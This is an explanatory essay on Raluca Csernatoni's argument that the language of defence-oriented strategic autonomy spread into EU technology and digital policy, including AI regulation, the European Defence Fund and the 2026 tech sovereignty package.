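# Raluca Csernatoni on the EU's "hegemonic imaginaries": from strategic autonomy in defence to technological sovereignty

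## What did strategic autonomy and technological sovereignty mean in the EU before 2022?

"Strategic autonomy" and "technological sovereignty" are phrases that European Union leaders use for the wish to depend less on outsiders, whether on the United States for military force or on American and Chinese firms for technology. In September 2022 Raluca Csernatoni, a scholar of European security and defence who concentrates on new technologies such as AI, published an article about them in the journal *European Security*. Csernatoni (2022), in *The EU's hegemonic imaginaries*, argued that a way of speaking that belonged to defence had moved into EU technology and digital policy and had given that policy a security purpose. (She holds posts at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and at Carnegie Europe, a think tank, according to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2025).)

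Roughly, strategic autonomy means the EU's ability to act on its own where it must. Technological sovereignty means its ability to make its own choices about key technologies without depending on foreign states or firms. Digital sovereignty is the same idea applied to data, networks, cloud services and software, and EU officials often use the two sovereignty terms interchangeably. Military autonomy and digital sovereignty have largely separate histories, and readers need to know both to judge whether the language of defence spread to technology policy.

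### Who decides what

The EU's member states have pooled some powers and kept others. In most economic matters, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, and national ministers in the Council decide on them together with the elected European Parliament. The Commission also looks after the single market and runs the EU's spending programmes. But the member states dominate foreign and defence policy, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) explains. Heads of state and government set the direction in the European Council, and ministers decide by unanimity, so a single government can block almost any decision. The High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, brings defence proposals to the ministers and is also a vice-president of the Commission, according to the European Parliament's fact sheet *Common security and defence policy*.

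The arms industry falls under both systems. Making missiles is a matter of defence, but it is also an industrial activity, and the Commission has powers over industry and research. Molnár notes in *The Concepts of European Strategic Autonomy and European Sovereignty* that the treaties forbid using the EU budget for military operations, so the European Defence Fund, the EU programme for joint defence research and development, is based on treaty articles about industrial competitiveness and research. The Commission thus became involved in defence through industrial and technology policy.

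"Sovereignty" is an odd word to use for the EU. In its classical sense, sovereignty belongs to a state, which has supreme authority over a territory and its people. The EU is not a state, and it has no army, police service or criminal courts of its own. Molnár points out that its treaties contain no reference to sovereignty exercised at the European level. Molnár also distinguishes sovereignty, the legal right to rule, from autonomy, the practical ability to carry out what one has decided, which a state may lack even when it has the right. On this distinction, the EU could sensibly want more autonomy, but a claim to sovereignty sounds like a claim to something only its member states have.

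Jean-Claude Juncker, then President of the Commission, answered this objection in 2018 by saying that European sovereignty grows out of national sovereignty and does not replace it. Bellanova, Carrapico and Duez (2022), in *Digital/sovereignty and European security integration*, answer it differently, by treating sovereignty as a claim that political actors make. In their account, even states never fully live up to this claim, but it still has consequences because people arrange institutions around it. On this view, the EU's talk of sovereignty can matter even if the EU is not a state, and one can ask when its officials began to claim sovereignty and over what.

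### Strategic autonomy: from Paris to Brussels

Strategic autonomy is an old French idea, but the term is newer than its association with Charles de Gaulle suggests. De Gaulle spoke of national independence, and in 1966 he took France out of NATO's American-led military integration while keeping it in the alliance. According to *Autonomie stratégique le nouveau Graal de la Défense européenne* (2019), "autonomie stratégique" first appeared in an official document in the French defence White Paper of June 1994. The 1972 White Paper had referred only to national independence. Fejérdy, in *European Strategic Autonomy and France*, describes the underlying principle as freedom of decision and action that is compatible with having allies. The 1994 White Paper also gave France the task of pushing for a defence dimension in the new European Union, since a medium-sized power could regain through Europe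 some of the freedom of action it was losing on its own.

The EU's inability to intervene on its own in the war in Yugoslavia gave other governments a reason to listen. In December 1998 France and Britain agreed at Saint-Malo that the EU should have "the capacity for autonomous action, backed up by credible military forces". The full text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Franco–British St. Malo Declaration* (1998), limits the use of these forces to international crises in which NATO as a whole was not engaged, and keeps NATO as the foundation of its members' collective defence. Six months after Saint-Malo, all the EU governments adopted the aim at a summit in Cologne, and by the end of 1999 they had settled on a reaction force of 50,000 to 60,000 troops. Even at Saint-Malo, the two governments had added that European forces needed "a strong and competitive European defence industry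 and technology".

According to Mauro (2021), in *Europe's Strategic Autonomy*, the original and clearest meaning of strategic autonomy is that Europeans should be able to manage a crisis in their neighbourhood when the Americans would rather stay out. The US government supported this aim.

The phrase "strategic autonomy" entered EU documents in 2013 through industrial policy. In July the Commission published a plan for the defence and security sector, in which it wrote that Europe needed "a certain degree of strategic autonomy" and had to be able to decide and act without relying on the capabilities of others. In December the heads of government declared that a stronger defence industry could enhance Europe's strategic autonomy. Molnár dates the first official mention to the December summit, but Mauro quotes the passage from the July plan, five months earlier. This small difference bears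 on Csernatoni's case because the Commission was already using a military term for industrial policy, where it had powers that it lacked over troops.

The best-known use of the term dates from June 2016. Federica Mogherini, then High Representative, wrote in her foreword to the European Union's *Shared Vision, Common Action* (2016), usually known as the EU Global Strategy, that the strategy "nurtures the ambition of strategic autonomy". The main text links "an appropriate level" of it to peace and security "within and beyond" Europe's borders, and promises more effort on defence, cyber security, counterterrorism, energy and strategic communications. It also affirms that member states "remain sovereign in their defence decisions". That November, ministers added that the EU should be able "to act autonomously when and where necessary and with partners wherever possible", a formula that officials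 have repeated ever since.

This was much broader than Saint-Malo. The aim had grown from an expeditionary force for crises abroad to responsibility for Europe's own security, and it was no longer clear where NATO's work stopped. Poland, the Baltic states and their Nordic neighbours objected because they feared that the plan would separate European defence from NATO and perhaps give the United States a reason to withdraw its troops. Mauro judged that the concept had become less precise as it gained acceptance.

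Josep Borrell, Mogherini's successor, then argued for extending strategic autonomy beyond defence. In a December 2020 essay, he described the military side as the most sensitive part of the problem, but wrote that the stakes "apply to a wide range of issues including trade, finance and investments". He thought the EU was already autonomous in trade, where it acts as one, but still had work to do in finance and investment. He also called strategic autonomy a "process of political survival", a phrase Csernatoni (2021) quotes in *The EU's Rise as a Defense Technological Power*, a policy paper she wrote the year before the journal article.

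Europeans who favoured freer trade saw these ideas as protectionist, and a softer version, "open strategic autonomy", gained support. Margrethe Vestager, a Commission vice-president, described it in May 2021 as a balance between building Europe's own capacity in strategic areas and spreading its trade across more partners. By September that year, the Commission had listed ten areas of action for it, one of which concerned defence.

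A public quarrel in November 2020 showed how much the meanings of strategic autonomy had come to differ. Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, the German defence minister, wrote that "illusions of European strategic autonomy must come to an end", because Europeans could not replace the United States as their security provider. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called this a misreading of history. But when an interviewer asked him what he meant by the term, he talked about the euro, technology and the reach of American law through the dollar, and concluded that autonomy is the idea that "we choose our own rules for ourselves". Kramp-Karrenbauer then explained that she too wanted Europeans to be able to act independently in their common interests, but rejected the idea of guaranteeing Europe's security without NATO and the United States. Mauro observes that the two had never been talking about the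 same thing.

### Digital sovereignty: data, platforms and spies

Digital sovereignty has a different origin, which Bellanova and colleagues trace to arguments in the late 1990s over American dominance of the internet. China and Russia responded by treating the network inside their borders as territory to be controlled. France and Germany took up the idea later, with different aims.

In France the discussion began in the mid to late 2000s and had little to do with the military. People had noticed that American companies were collecting and processing their personal data, and they asked whether citizens should have a say in this and whether the data should leave Europe. Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft also seemed to be taking profits and innovation abroad and leaving little room for French industry. The French state passed a law on the online exchange of copyrighted works in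 2009 and one that widened police powers against cyber-crime in 2011. It also tried to compete with American cloud computing through three projects between 2009 and 2012, Andromède, Cloudwatt and Numergy.

Security became a prominent concern in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that American intelligence services were carrying out worldwide surveillance. The German debate turned towards protecting the country's networks from outside interference, developing technology against surveillance and buying fewer foreign products. France and Germany also both concluded that they could not manage this alone. The French politician Catherine Morin-Desailly warned that year that Europe might become a "colony of the digital world", and in Germany Hans-Peter Friedrich called for a European infrastructure. According to Bellanova and colleagues, the Snowden affair sped up the move of both national debates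 to the EU level.

At first, the EU treated digital sovereignty as mostly an economic and legal matter. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, the agreement under which companies sent personal data to the United States, because the data was not adequately protected there. The judges did not mention digital sovereignty, so the ruling counts as part of its history only in hindsight. Günther Oettinger, the commissioner for the digital economy, used the term in 2016, when he presented the plan for a single digital market as a way to secure "Europe's digital sovereignty and competitiveness in a lasting fashion". He meant an EU that could compete economically with the United States, China, Russia and India. Viviane Reding, in a speech the same year, wanted to use European sovereignty to set global standards for data protection.

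The concerns about markets, privacy, European values and security were related, but until 2019 the EU institutions often dealt with them separately. Ursula von der Leyen then made technological sovereignty part of her programme as incoming President of the Commission, writing that Europe had to lead the change to a new digital world by "achieving technological and digital sovereignty". The other institutions soon took up the theme. During its 2020 Council presidency, Germany linked digital sovereignty to people's livelihoods and the safety of citizens.

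### One vocabulary, 2019–2021

In a speech at the Sorbonne in September 2017, Macron had already named defence and digital technology among six keys to European sovereignty. *Debunking Strategic Autonomy*, an EU Cyber Direct blog post from about 2021, credits one of his speeches from around 2017 with starting the wider debate. The term "strategic autonomy" spread from defence to the digital field, then to finance, energy, materials and space, and in 2020, during the pandemic, to health and vaccines. All these uses reflected a feeling that Europe was too dependent on foreign suppliers and too exposed to big powers.

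The new Commission encouraged the mixing of the two ideas. Von der Leyen promised a "geopolitical" Commission, and Borrell said the EU must "learn the language of power". Csernatoni wrote in her 2021 paper that the Commission was circulating notions of technological, digital and data sovereignty "derived from discussions on strategic autonomy and defense sovereignty".

Technological sovereignty may not have derived from strategic autonomy in defence. French and German worries about data and platforms had their own sources and predated Borrell's essay by years. Mawdsley, in *How the Past and the Future shaped the European Defence Fund*, finds that unease about depending on American technology has been behind European initiatives in both industry and defence since the 1960s. The two ideas may have developed separately from this older worry and converged after 2019, without either borrowing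 from the other. The dates do not rule out Csernatoni's reading, since the Commission did come to use the same vocabulary for both. But the appearance of both terms in the same speeches is not enough to show that digital policy took its logic from defence.

The available definitions are little help in deciding. In a report of Belgium's Cyber Security Coalition, Csernatoni quotes von der Leyen's definition of technological sovereignty as "the capability that Europe must have to make its own choices", according to its own values and rules. Apart from the mention of technology that follows, this is very nearly what Macron had said about strategic autonomy. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, said more concretely that digital sovereignty rested on "computing power, control over our data and secure connectivity", but he didn't specify how much of each would be enough. Strategic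 autonomy had no official definition, only the ministers' formula of 2016. The EU Cyber Direct post proposes that sovereignty is the goal and strategic autonomy a means to it, but politicians continued to use the terms loosely. Von der Leyen left "strategic autonomy" out of her State of the Union speech in September 2021. By Mauro's account, "European sovereignty" and "capacity and freedom to act" were then replacing it because they alarmed fewer people.

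Vague terms made agreement easier and postponed the question of money. Nobody knew how much strategic autonomy as a whole would cost. The same blog post reports that the EU would have needed to invest an estimated €30 billion to €65 billion to keep up with the United States and China in AI alone, compared with the €5 billion to €10 billion it was then investing.

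## What does Csernatoni argue, and what is a hegemonic imaginary?

By 2021 EU leaders were using almost the same words for defence and digital policy, without having agreed on what the words meant. In the abstract of her 2022 article, Csernatoni asks whether this had "transplanted" a logic of high politics into fields of lower politics. She broadly concludes that it had.

High politics means matters on which a state's survival may depend, above all defence and diplomacy. Low politics covers most other matters, such as trade, product standards, research grants and telecoms rules. In the 1960s the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann used the distinction to explain why European governments had integrated their markets but not their armies. He thought they would bargain over tariffs because they could make up a loss in one deal with a gain in the next, but would not take that risk with their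 security.

### From vocabulary to policy

When people say "strategic autonomy" or "sovereignty", they imply that something vital is at stake and that dependence on outsiders is dangerous in itself. When a commissioner says that Europe needs sovereignty in cloud computing, for example, a question about prices and suppliers takes on some of the seriousness of defence. Csernatoni argues that such language raises the priority of technology and digital policy and opens "windows of opportunity" for the EU, moments when governments may accept proposals they would otherwise have rejected. Over time, people who govern technology come to take its security purpose for granted, a process she calls "mainstreaming a security imaginary".

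Csernatoni does not think the EU has settled what the words mean. Their meaning shifts as officials in defence, technology and digital policy pursue overlapping "sovereignty" agendas. But she expects these uses to add up to a more unified picture of the EU as strategically independent and technologically sovereign. She claims only a "potential impact" of this picture on how far European countries integrate their security policies. She is less cautious about the transplant itself, asking whether it took place and then describing its effects as fact in the next sentence.

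There is also some doubt about whether the language moved from defence to technology, as the article's title suggests. Bellanova and colleagues, who introduced the journal issue in which the article appeared, describe nearly the reverse. They summarise it as a study of how EU actors use the rhetoric of digital sovereignty to frame the defence industry. Both movements may have happened, since the abstract covers the defence industry, dual-use research (research with civilian and military uses) and digital technology together. But if the borrowing went both ways, "transplant" is too strong a word, and "a vocabulary that several fields built up together" would be a better description. This would be consistent with E-International Relations' *Interview* (2025), in which Csernatoni says that strategic autonomy began as a "defence-industrial slogan", which already makes it partly a matter of economic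 policy.

### What is an imaginary?

Social scientists use "imaginary" as a noun for a picture of social life that many people share and act on. The word doesn't imply that what is pictured is unreal, as it does in ordinary English. Biegon, Ølgaard and Watts (2026), in *Interrogating the imaginary turn*, distinguish an imaginary from imagination, which is mainly a capacity of individuals. The standard example is the nation, which Benedict Anderson described as an imagined community. Nations are real, but they exist because people picture them. Members of a nation will never meet most of their compatriots, yet they pay taxes and sometimes die for them.

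Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who work in science and technology studies, introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" in 2009. They compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea, where the reactors were much alike but the governments had different ideas of what kind of society the reactors were for. American officials presented the state as a regulator that kept a dangerous technology contained, while South Korean officials presented nuclear power as a means of national development.

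Their first definition covered only "nation-specific" projects, which would have excluded the EU. In 2015 Jasanoff dropped that restriction and redefined sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people hope to reach through science and technology. Biegon and colleagues point out that the new definition let scholars study bodies other than states, but it left out visions that no institution had taken up.

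The term "security imaginary" has a separate and older history. Jutta Weldes defined it in a 1999 book on the Cuban missile crisis as a "structure of well-established meanings and social relations" from which people build their representations of international affairs. American officials took it as obvious that the Soviet missiles in Cuba were an act of aggression and had to go. Soviet and Cuban leaders described the same missiles as protection for an island that American-backed exiles had invaded the year before. Weldes argued that the American version came to look like plain fact in Washington because officials already had a stock of ideas about who "we" were, who the enemy was and how such an enemy behaved, and they interpreted the photographs of the missile sites accordingly.

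Csernatoni combines the two traditions. According to Biegon and colleagues, she draws on the sociotechnical literature to study how visions of autonomy and sovereignty reshaped what she calls the EU's "collective security imaginary-building process". The combination suits the case, because a technologically sovereign Europe is both a future its supporters want and their answer to a danger. It is less clear that this vision met Jasanoff's condition in 2022. Institutions had adopted the words, but if the meaning was "not yet fixed", they had hardly stabilised a single vision, so "building process" may be the more accurate description.

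A year later, in *Disruptive Technologies for Security and Defence*, Csernatoni and Martins (2023) asked how a vision becomes stable. They describe "vanguards", groups that promote their idea of innovation until organisations build it into their routines and equipment. The European Defence Fund is one of their examples of the EU putting political and financial capital behind such an idea.

### Why "hegemonic"?

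Csernatoni uses "hegemonic" to describe dominance over meaning. An imaginary is hegemonic when people who might have objected to it treat it as common sense. "The EU's hegemonic imaginaries" therefore doesn't refer to European dreams of military domination, even though a hegemon in international relations is usually a state that dominates others, as the United States did after 1945.

This usage goes back to the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci. He asked why people consent to an order that does not serve them, and answered that a ruling group leads partly by getting others to see the world as it does. In *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy*, first published in 1985, Laclau and Mouffe (2001) kept this idea but dropped Gramsci's assumption that the leading group must be a social class. They treated hegemony as a contest over meaning that any political group can enter.

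In their theory, a word gets its meaning only from the other words people link it to. "Sovereignty" comes to mean something different if politicians keep linking it to data centres and chip factories rather than to borders and parliaments. A floating signifier is a word, such as "democracy" or "freedom", that rival groups each try to define in their own favour. A hegemonic intervention is an attempt to end that rivalry by making one definition seem natural. *Conceptualizing European Strategic Autonomy* (Rekowski, 2023) places Csernatoni's article among studies that combine this kind of discourse theory with science and technology studies.

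The phrase "*open* strategic autonomy" is a small example. The free traders who preferred it changed what strategic autonomy meant, but also accepted that trade policy should be about autonomy. Hegemonic terms typically gain ground this way, when their critics begin to argue about the right version of them. Still, von der Leyen would hardly have dropped the term from her 2021 State of the Union speech if everyone had taken it for common sense.

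Laclau's later work suggests how Csernatoni can hold two claims that can seem contradictory: that the meaning of the words is unsettled, and that they help to unify the picture of the EU. He called a signifier "empty" when it has lost so much of its particular content that it can stand for many different demands. A French official who wants European weapons, a German one who worries about American surveillance and a commissioner who wants more research money can all support "sovereignty" because nobody has defined it. Rekowski notes that Csernatoni treats strategic autonomy as an empty or floating signifier, and likewise describes it as a concept that different actors fill with different meanings.

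But people can agree on a term without committing to a policy. In the interview with E-International Relations, Csernatoni says the term's flexibility makes the goal of depending less on others clearer but complicates the means, because governments and EU institutions interpret it differently and set up overlapping funding schemes. She calls strategic autonomy a "mobilising myth" that justifies investment and cooperation without specifying what to buy or build. So the more unified imaginary in the 2022 article may be a shared picture of the EU with little common policy behind it.

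### Travelling and stretching

Csernatoni describes the spread of the two terms as conceptual "travelling" and "stretching", expressions from comparative politics that Giovanni Sartori discussed in 1970. A concept travels when scholars apply it to new cases. Sartori's rule was that they must usually drop some of its defining features to do this, so that it covers more cases but is less informative about each. They stretch the concept if they apply it to cases it does not fit and treat its meaning as unchanged.

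Strategic autonomy shows the difference. In the military version that Rekowski reconstructs, it means the ability to deploy force, the industry to equip that force, and the political capacity to decide when and why to use it. In the later, broader version, it still means a capacity to act, but not only a military one. This broader use would be legitimate travelling if speakers no longer suggested that survival is at stake, but on Csernatoni's account they still suggest it is.

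Sartori and Laclau are hard to combine, though. Sartori thinks stretching is a mistake that careful scholars avoid, while Laclau and Mouffe hold that no political word ever had a fixed meaning, so there is no proper meaning to stretch. To use both, one has to treat the military sense of strategic autonomy as earlier but not as correct. One can then trace how speakers changed the meaning without saying they misused the term.

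### Constructivist and critical

Csernatoni takes a constructivist approach, which in international relations means that shared ideas help to form interests. On this view, before EU governments can have an interest in secure technology, they have to decide what counts as secure, whose security is in question and which dependencies matter. A simpler theory would take that interest as given and treat the language of sovereignty as a way to express it. Europeans had depended on American software for decades before many of them called it a problem of sovereignty. Their circumstances also changed, notably with the Snowden revelations, so the constructivist claim is only that shared ideas help to determine how people interpret such changes.

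It is also critical, in that it examines whom a meaning serves and what it hides. In the interview with E-International Relations, Csernatoni advises young scholars to ask "who benefits, who is excluded". Her own account points to the EU institutions as beneficiaries. She says strategic autonomy is powerful because it joins digital issues to security and so justifies "expansive EU intervention in various policy fields". The Commission has the most obvious motive, since it has powers over industry but not over troops, though this does not prove that it chose the words for this reason. Csernatoni also warns that, without clear measures of success, "strategic autonomy" may obscure trade-offs between openness, competitiveness and values.

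### An illustration: the missing chips

Suppose European carmakers have to stop their production lines because they cannot get computer chips, as many did in 2021. This example does not come from Csernatoni's article.

One official describes this as a market problem. Carmakers cut their orders when they expected sales to fall, chip factories sold the spare capacity to makers of laptops and phones, and demand for cars then recovered sooner than expected. On this description, the problem is mainly for purchasing managers and their suppliers to solve, perhaps with an economics ministry monitoring the situation. The companies can sign longer contracts, hold larger stocks and design cars that accept more than one kind of chip, all at their own expense. A public subsidy would look suspicious, since EU law restricts state aid that distorts competition, and higher prices should attract new factories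 anyway.

A second official describes the same shortage as a threat to sovereignty. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims, and American companies supply much of the software and machinery for making them. A foreign government could therefore halt European industry, and armies need chips too. Heads of government and defence ministries now have a reason to take part, and the Commission can present itself as the body that acts for Europe as a whole. Subsidised factories, export controls, vetoes on foreign takeovers and powers to make manufacturers serve critical customers first all become plausible. The money can come from public budgets for industry, research or even defence. A factory that will never make a profit may still seem worth building, because defence spending isn't expected to make a profit.

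Both officials have their facts right. The first overlooks that no supply contract will protect a carmaker from a blockade of Taiwan. The second may overlook that the carmakers were mostly short of older, cheaper chips, so an advanced chip factory in Europe would not have kept their production lines running. The word "sovereignty" also does not draw attention to the companies that would receive the subsidy.

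EU leaders have in fact talked like the second official. According to Defence Industry Europe's *The European Union as a Strategic Autonomous and Defence Technological Actor*, in 2022 they named semiconductors and raw materials as sectors where the EU would reduce its foreign dependence and build its sovereignty. Monsees and Lambach, in *Digital sovereignty, geopolitical imaginaries, and the reproduction of European identity*, study the chip industry alongside 5G mobile networks and the European cloud project Gaia-X. They argue that the EU's digital sovereignty practices draw on images of geopolitical threat and are part of its search for its own position in the "tech war" between the United States and China.

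### What can this kind of analysis show?

According to the abstract, Csernatoni's evidence is the EU's rhetoric and the spread of "sovereignty" agendas across defence, technology and digital policy. Biegon and colleagues found that most researchers on imaginaries likewise analyse discourse, mainly official speeches, strategies and policy reports. They also found that these researchers tend to ask "how-possible" questions instead of testing hypotheses about causes. In the chip example, a how-possible question would be how it became reasonable for the Commission to present a factory subsidy as a matter of security, while a causal question would be why governments agreed to pay for it.

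Texts are good evidence on the first question because they can show which descriptions of a problem were in circulation, when a phrase moved from one field to another, and which remedies people could propose without sounding absurd. They are weak evidence on the second. The shortage itself, lobbying by manufacturers, or fear of American subsidies might have led to the same factory, with officials adding the language of sovereignty afterwards to win support for a decision they had already made. The published speeches would read the same in either case. Telling the two explanations apart would require other evidence, such as early drafts, interviews with negotiators, or cases in which officials used the same words and no funding followed.

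A defender of the method could reply that it was never meant to find causes, and that a subsidy "for sovereignty" is a different policy from a subsidy for jobs, even if the sum is the same. That is a fair answer to someone who demands statistical tests. But Csernatoni also claims in the abstract that a logic opens windows of opportunity for policymakers. This implies that they got policies through that might otherwise have failed, which an analysis of rhetoric cannot establish by itself.

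## How did the European Commission bring AI and digital policy under the language of sovereignty?

The Commission's own documents make it easier to check whether the language of sovereignty changed policy. Csernatoni mapped many of them in two papers for the Carnegie Endowment in 2021. The August paper sorts the EU's efforts into four groups: defence research, civilian research and digitalisation, the protection of infrastructure and supplies, and regulation. She wrote it for policymakers and described a new "narrative", without the journal article's theory of imaginaries. The Commission was active in all four areas but had less experience in defence. It had regulated markets for decades and had only just acquired a defence budget.

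### A defence budget for the Commission

The Commission began funding defence research through two trial programmes, worth €600 million in total, before it asked for a much larger budget. The European Defence Fund (EDF) replaced these programmes in 2021, with about €8 billion for 2021–2027, a third of it for research and the rest for developing equipment. According to *EDF 2.0* (Taylor, 2026), only Germany and France in the EU have larger defence research and development budgets, and the fund pays for about half of the EU's collaborative defence research.

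Csernatoni's second paper, the Carnegie Endowment's *The EU's Defense Ambitions* (2021), examines why governments let the Commission into defence, a field they had kept for themselves. She argues that Brexit, doubts about the United States, years of falling defence budgets and an arms industry worried about foreign competition together gave the Commission "a window of opportunity". She calls it a "supranational policy entrepreneur", meaning that it set much of the agenda itself instead of only carrying out what governments had agreed. Arms companies helped through their representatives on the expert groups that advised the Commission on research priorities. Civil society groups and members of parliament were largely absent from these groups. She finds democratic control weak, partly because EU policymaking tends to keep matters "as technical and bureaucratic as possible".

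This account does not fit easily with the journal article's abstract, in which the logic of high politics opens windows of opportunity. In the working paper, events open most of those windows, so language explains less. The direction of influence also differs, since the Commission brought the methods of low politics, such as research grants, into defence.

The fund's budget is also a problem for the argument. The Commission proposed €13 billion and got about €8 billion. (Taylor gives the same cut in 2018 prices, from €11.45 billion to €7.01 billion.) Governments cut a programme for moving troops and equipment across borders even more sharply, from €5.76 billion to €1.5 billion. Csernatoni suggests that some governments wanted a smaller EU budget overall, and that others expected to pay more into the fund than they would get out. Although they had all signed up to strategic autonomy, governments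 haggled over the fund much as they do over farm subsidies. Still, without the language of strategic autonomy there might have been no fund at all.

The rules set aside up to 8% of the smaller total, at most about €640 million over seven years, for disruptive technologies. These are technologies that could bring radical change but have a high risk of failure. Csernatoni doubted the money would be enough.

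Governments still have not handed over control. A development project needs a letter of intent from a defence ministry and money from sources outside the fund. Taylor reports that member states, "especially Germany and France", remain reluctant to let Brussels make strategic choices about defence research. When the Commission evaluated the fund in June 2025, none of its projects had finished.

The EDF generally does not fund companies controlled by owners from outside the EU and Norway, a rule that reappears in later digital policy. The rule is meant to keep intellectual property from funded projects in Europe and free of foreign export restrictions. The American and British governments strongly opposed it during the negotiations.

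### One list for civilian and military technology

In February 2021 the European Commission tried to connect its new defence programme to its civilian ones through its *Action Plan on synergies between civil, defence and space industries*. The Commission wanted better coordination among its own funding programmes and more "spin-offs" from military to civilian use. The plan opens with an example of a spin-off: Nils Bohlin, a Swedish engineer, worked on ejector seats for fighter jets and then designed the three-point seat belt for a car maker. The Commission also wanted "spin-ins", where arms makers take up civilian inventions. Spin-ins matter most for AI, because the Commission had noticed that start-ups and other civilian firms increasingly drive innovation in defence.

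Csernatoni counted eight uses of "technological sovereignty" (there are nine) and 31 of "synergies" in the 17-page document. She took these counts as a sign of a more comprehensive civil-military approach to innovation. This evidence is thin because "synergies" is in the document's title and mostly refers to avoiding duplicate spending.

In its industrial strategy of March 2020, the Commission wrote that strategic autonomy was about "reducing dependence on others for things we need the most". Eleven months later, in the Action Plan, it described critical technologies as ones that contribute to technological sovereignty by reducing the risk of "overdependence on others for things we need the most". The Commission had reused its definition of one term, almost word for word, for the other. This is about the closest the documents come to showing that ideas were transferred from strategic autonomy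 to technological sovereignty. But the strategic autonomy of 2020 already covered food, raw materials and infrastructure. The Commission was copying from its own industrial policy, where the term had already lost its military meaning.

Under the plan, a technology was critical only if it was relevant to defence, space and civilian industry alike. AI, cloud computing, semiconductors, quantum technology and robotics all met this condition. The Commission promised an observatory to monitor these technologies and write a classified report on Europe's dependencies every two years. The Commission would then use the reports to draw up technology roadmaps and possibly launch large projects. It started three projects immediately, including one to help makers of civilian and military drones learn from each other.

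This fits Csernatoni's argument better than any speech does, because an official who plans AI funding from such a roadmap has military needs in view, whether or not anyone mentions sovereignty. However, Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, kept its "exclusive focus on civil applications". Civilian and military researchers now appeared in one plan, but the Commission still paid them from separate budgets and under separate rules.

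### How AI rules became a form of power

The EU's AI policy began as a civilian project. The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists AI's expected benefits, starting with better diagnoses, more efficient farming and the fight against climate change, with "the security of Europeans" near the end. The Commission proposed an "ecosystem of excellence", based on research partnerships and investment, and an "ecosystem of trust", based on a legal framework to protect safety and fundamental rights. It expressly left out military AI, in a passage that The IT Law Wiki reproduces.

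Thierry Breton invoked sovereignty when he presented the paper together with a data strategy. In a statement printed in IIA's *European Commission presents strategies for data and Artificial Intelligence*, he said Europe could lead the race for big data and "preserve its technological sovereignty, industrial leadership and economic competitiveness". He added that this would benefit European consumers, an argument about economic gain more than survival.

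Breton was well placed to use the language of one policy field in another. He had been France's finance minister and had run the technology company Atos, and as commissioner he was responsible for industry, digital policy, the defence industry and space. A conference paper, *French Sociotechnical Imaginaries of Strategic Autonomy* (2022), singles out his speeches as clear evidence that the concept of strategic autonomy had broadened. It traces the ideas to France, where defence firms have had an unusually prominent place in economic planning. If that is right, the apparent move from defence to technology partly reflects a French habit of treating the two together, which Breton brought to Brussels.

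In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act. It sorted uses of AI by risk, banned a few, such as social scoring, and put strict obligations on others, such as remote biometric identification. One can defend these rules on grounds of rights and safety alone, but the Commission also argued, in a passage Csernatoni quotes, that common action by the Union could "protect the Union's digital sovereignty" and use its regulatory powers "to shape global rules and standards".

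That passage comes from the explanatory memorandum, where the Commission has to show that the EU should act at all, and this helps to explain it. Under the principle of subsidiarity, the EU may legislate in shared fields only if member states could not achieve the aim well enough separately. A single country can ban social scoring, but would find it much harder to influence what American and Chinese companies build. Appealing to sovereignty therefore let the Commission argue for EU-level law more easily than appealing to rights and safety did, and the argument also favoured the Commission's own role.

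A safety rule can be a source of power for the EU because its market is too large for most foreign companies to give up, so they follow its rules there. Many then find it cheaper to sell one version of a product everywhere than to maintain two. Other governments may copy the rule once they see that companies can comply with it. This is called the "Brussels effect", and the usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. EU leaders also linked this influence to individuals by describing people's control over their own data as a sovereign right. "Sovereignty" then covered people's control over their data, the EU's authority over its market and its influence on the rest of the world.

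In 2021, Csernatoni warned that the EU might find it hard to set global rules for AI and would have to produce leading technology, "not just regulation".

The AI Act itself probably doesn't have a security purpose. A law meant to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers would treat them differently from European ones, and the AI Act doesn't. A developer in California has the same duties as one in Lyon when it sells the same system in the EU. The scope of the final law, which the EU adopted in 2024, also suggests this. The Commission's proposal had excluded systems for exclusively military purposes. Parliament and the member states widened the exclusion to military, defence and national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company does the work. One reason they gave was that national security remains each member state's responsibility. A system that a company sells for both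 civilian and military use still has to comply.

The exclusion does show how much weight security carries, as a defender of Csernatoni could argue, since governments exempted their armies from rules they thought necessary for everyone else. But it does not show that the logic of defence was brought into digital policy, because here governments treated the two as separate and left defence outside the rules.

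Other measures on her 2021 map are better examples. In January 2020 the Commission endorsed a set of measures for the security of 5G mobile networks, prompted mainly by fear that China could interfere through companies under its influence. EU rules on screening foreign investment took effect that October, and the Commission also worked on tighter export controls for surveillance technology. The 5G and investment rules take into account who the supplier or buyer is and which government is behind them. These rules are security policy in a digital or commercial field, but they respond to fairly specific risks and could have been adopted without any general talk of sovereignty.

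### From rules to supply

When von der Leyen's second Commission took office in December 2024, Henna Virkkunen became Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy. Her job title put "tech sovereignty", an expression already used in speeches, next to "security". Andrius Kubilius became the EU's first commissioner for defence and took over the defence industry and space. Breton had managed both of these fields together with digital policy, which now had a separate commissioner.

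On 3 June 2026, after several postponements, the Commission presented a Technological Sovereignty Package. It contains two proposed laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, along with a strategy for open-source software and a plan for AI in the energy sector. Its tone is more urgent than in 2020. In the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), von der Leyen warns against relying on foreign technology to run hospitals and power grids.

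The package also defines technological sovereignty, which earlier documents mostly did not. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) describes it as Europe's ability to "develop, control and scale" the technologies, infrastructure, services and data that underpin its economy, security and society, while reducing strategic dependencies and resisting foreign interference. This goes further than von der Leyen's earlier definition, which covered only Europe's ability to make its own choices, because Europe should now also be able to make the technologies and services it relies on, or at least control them.

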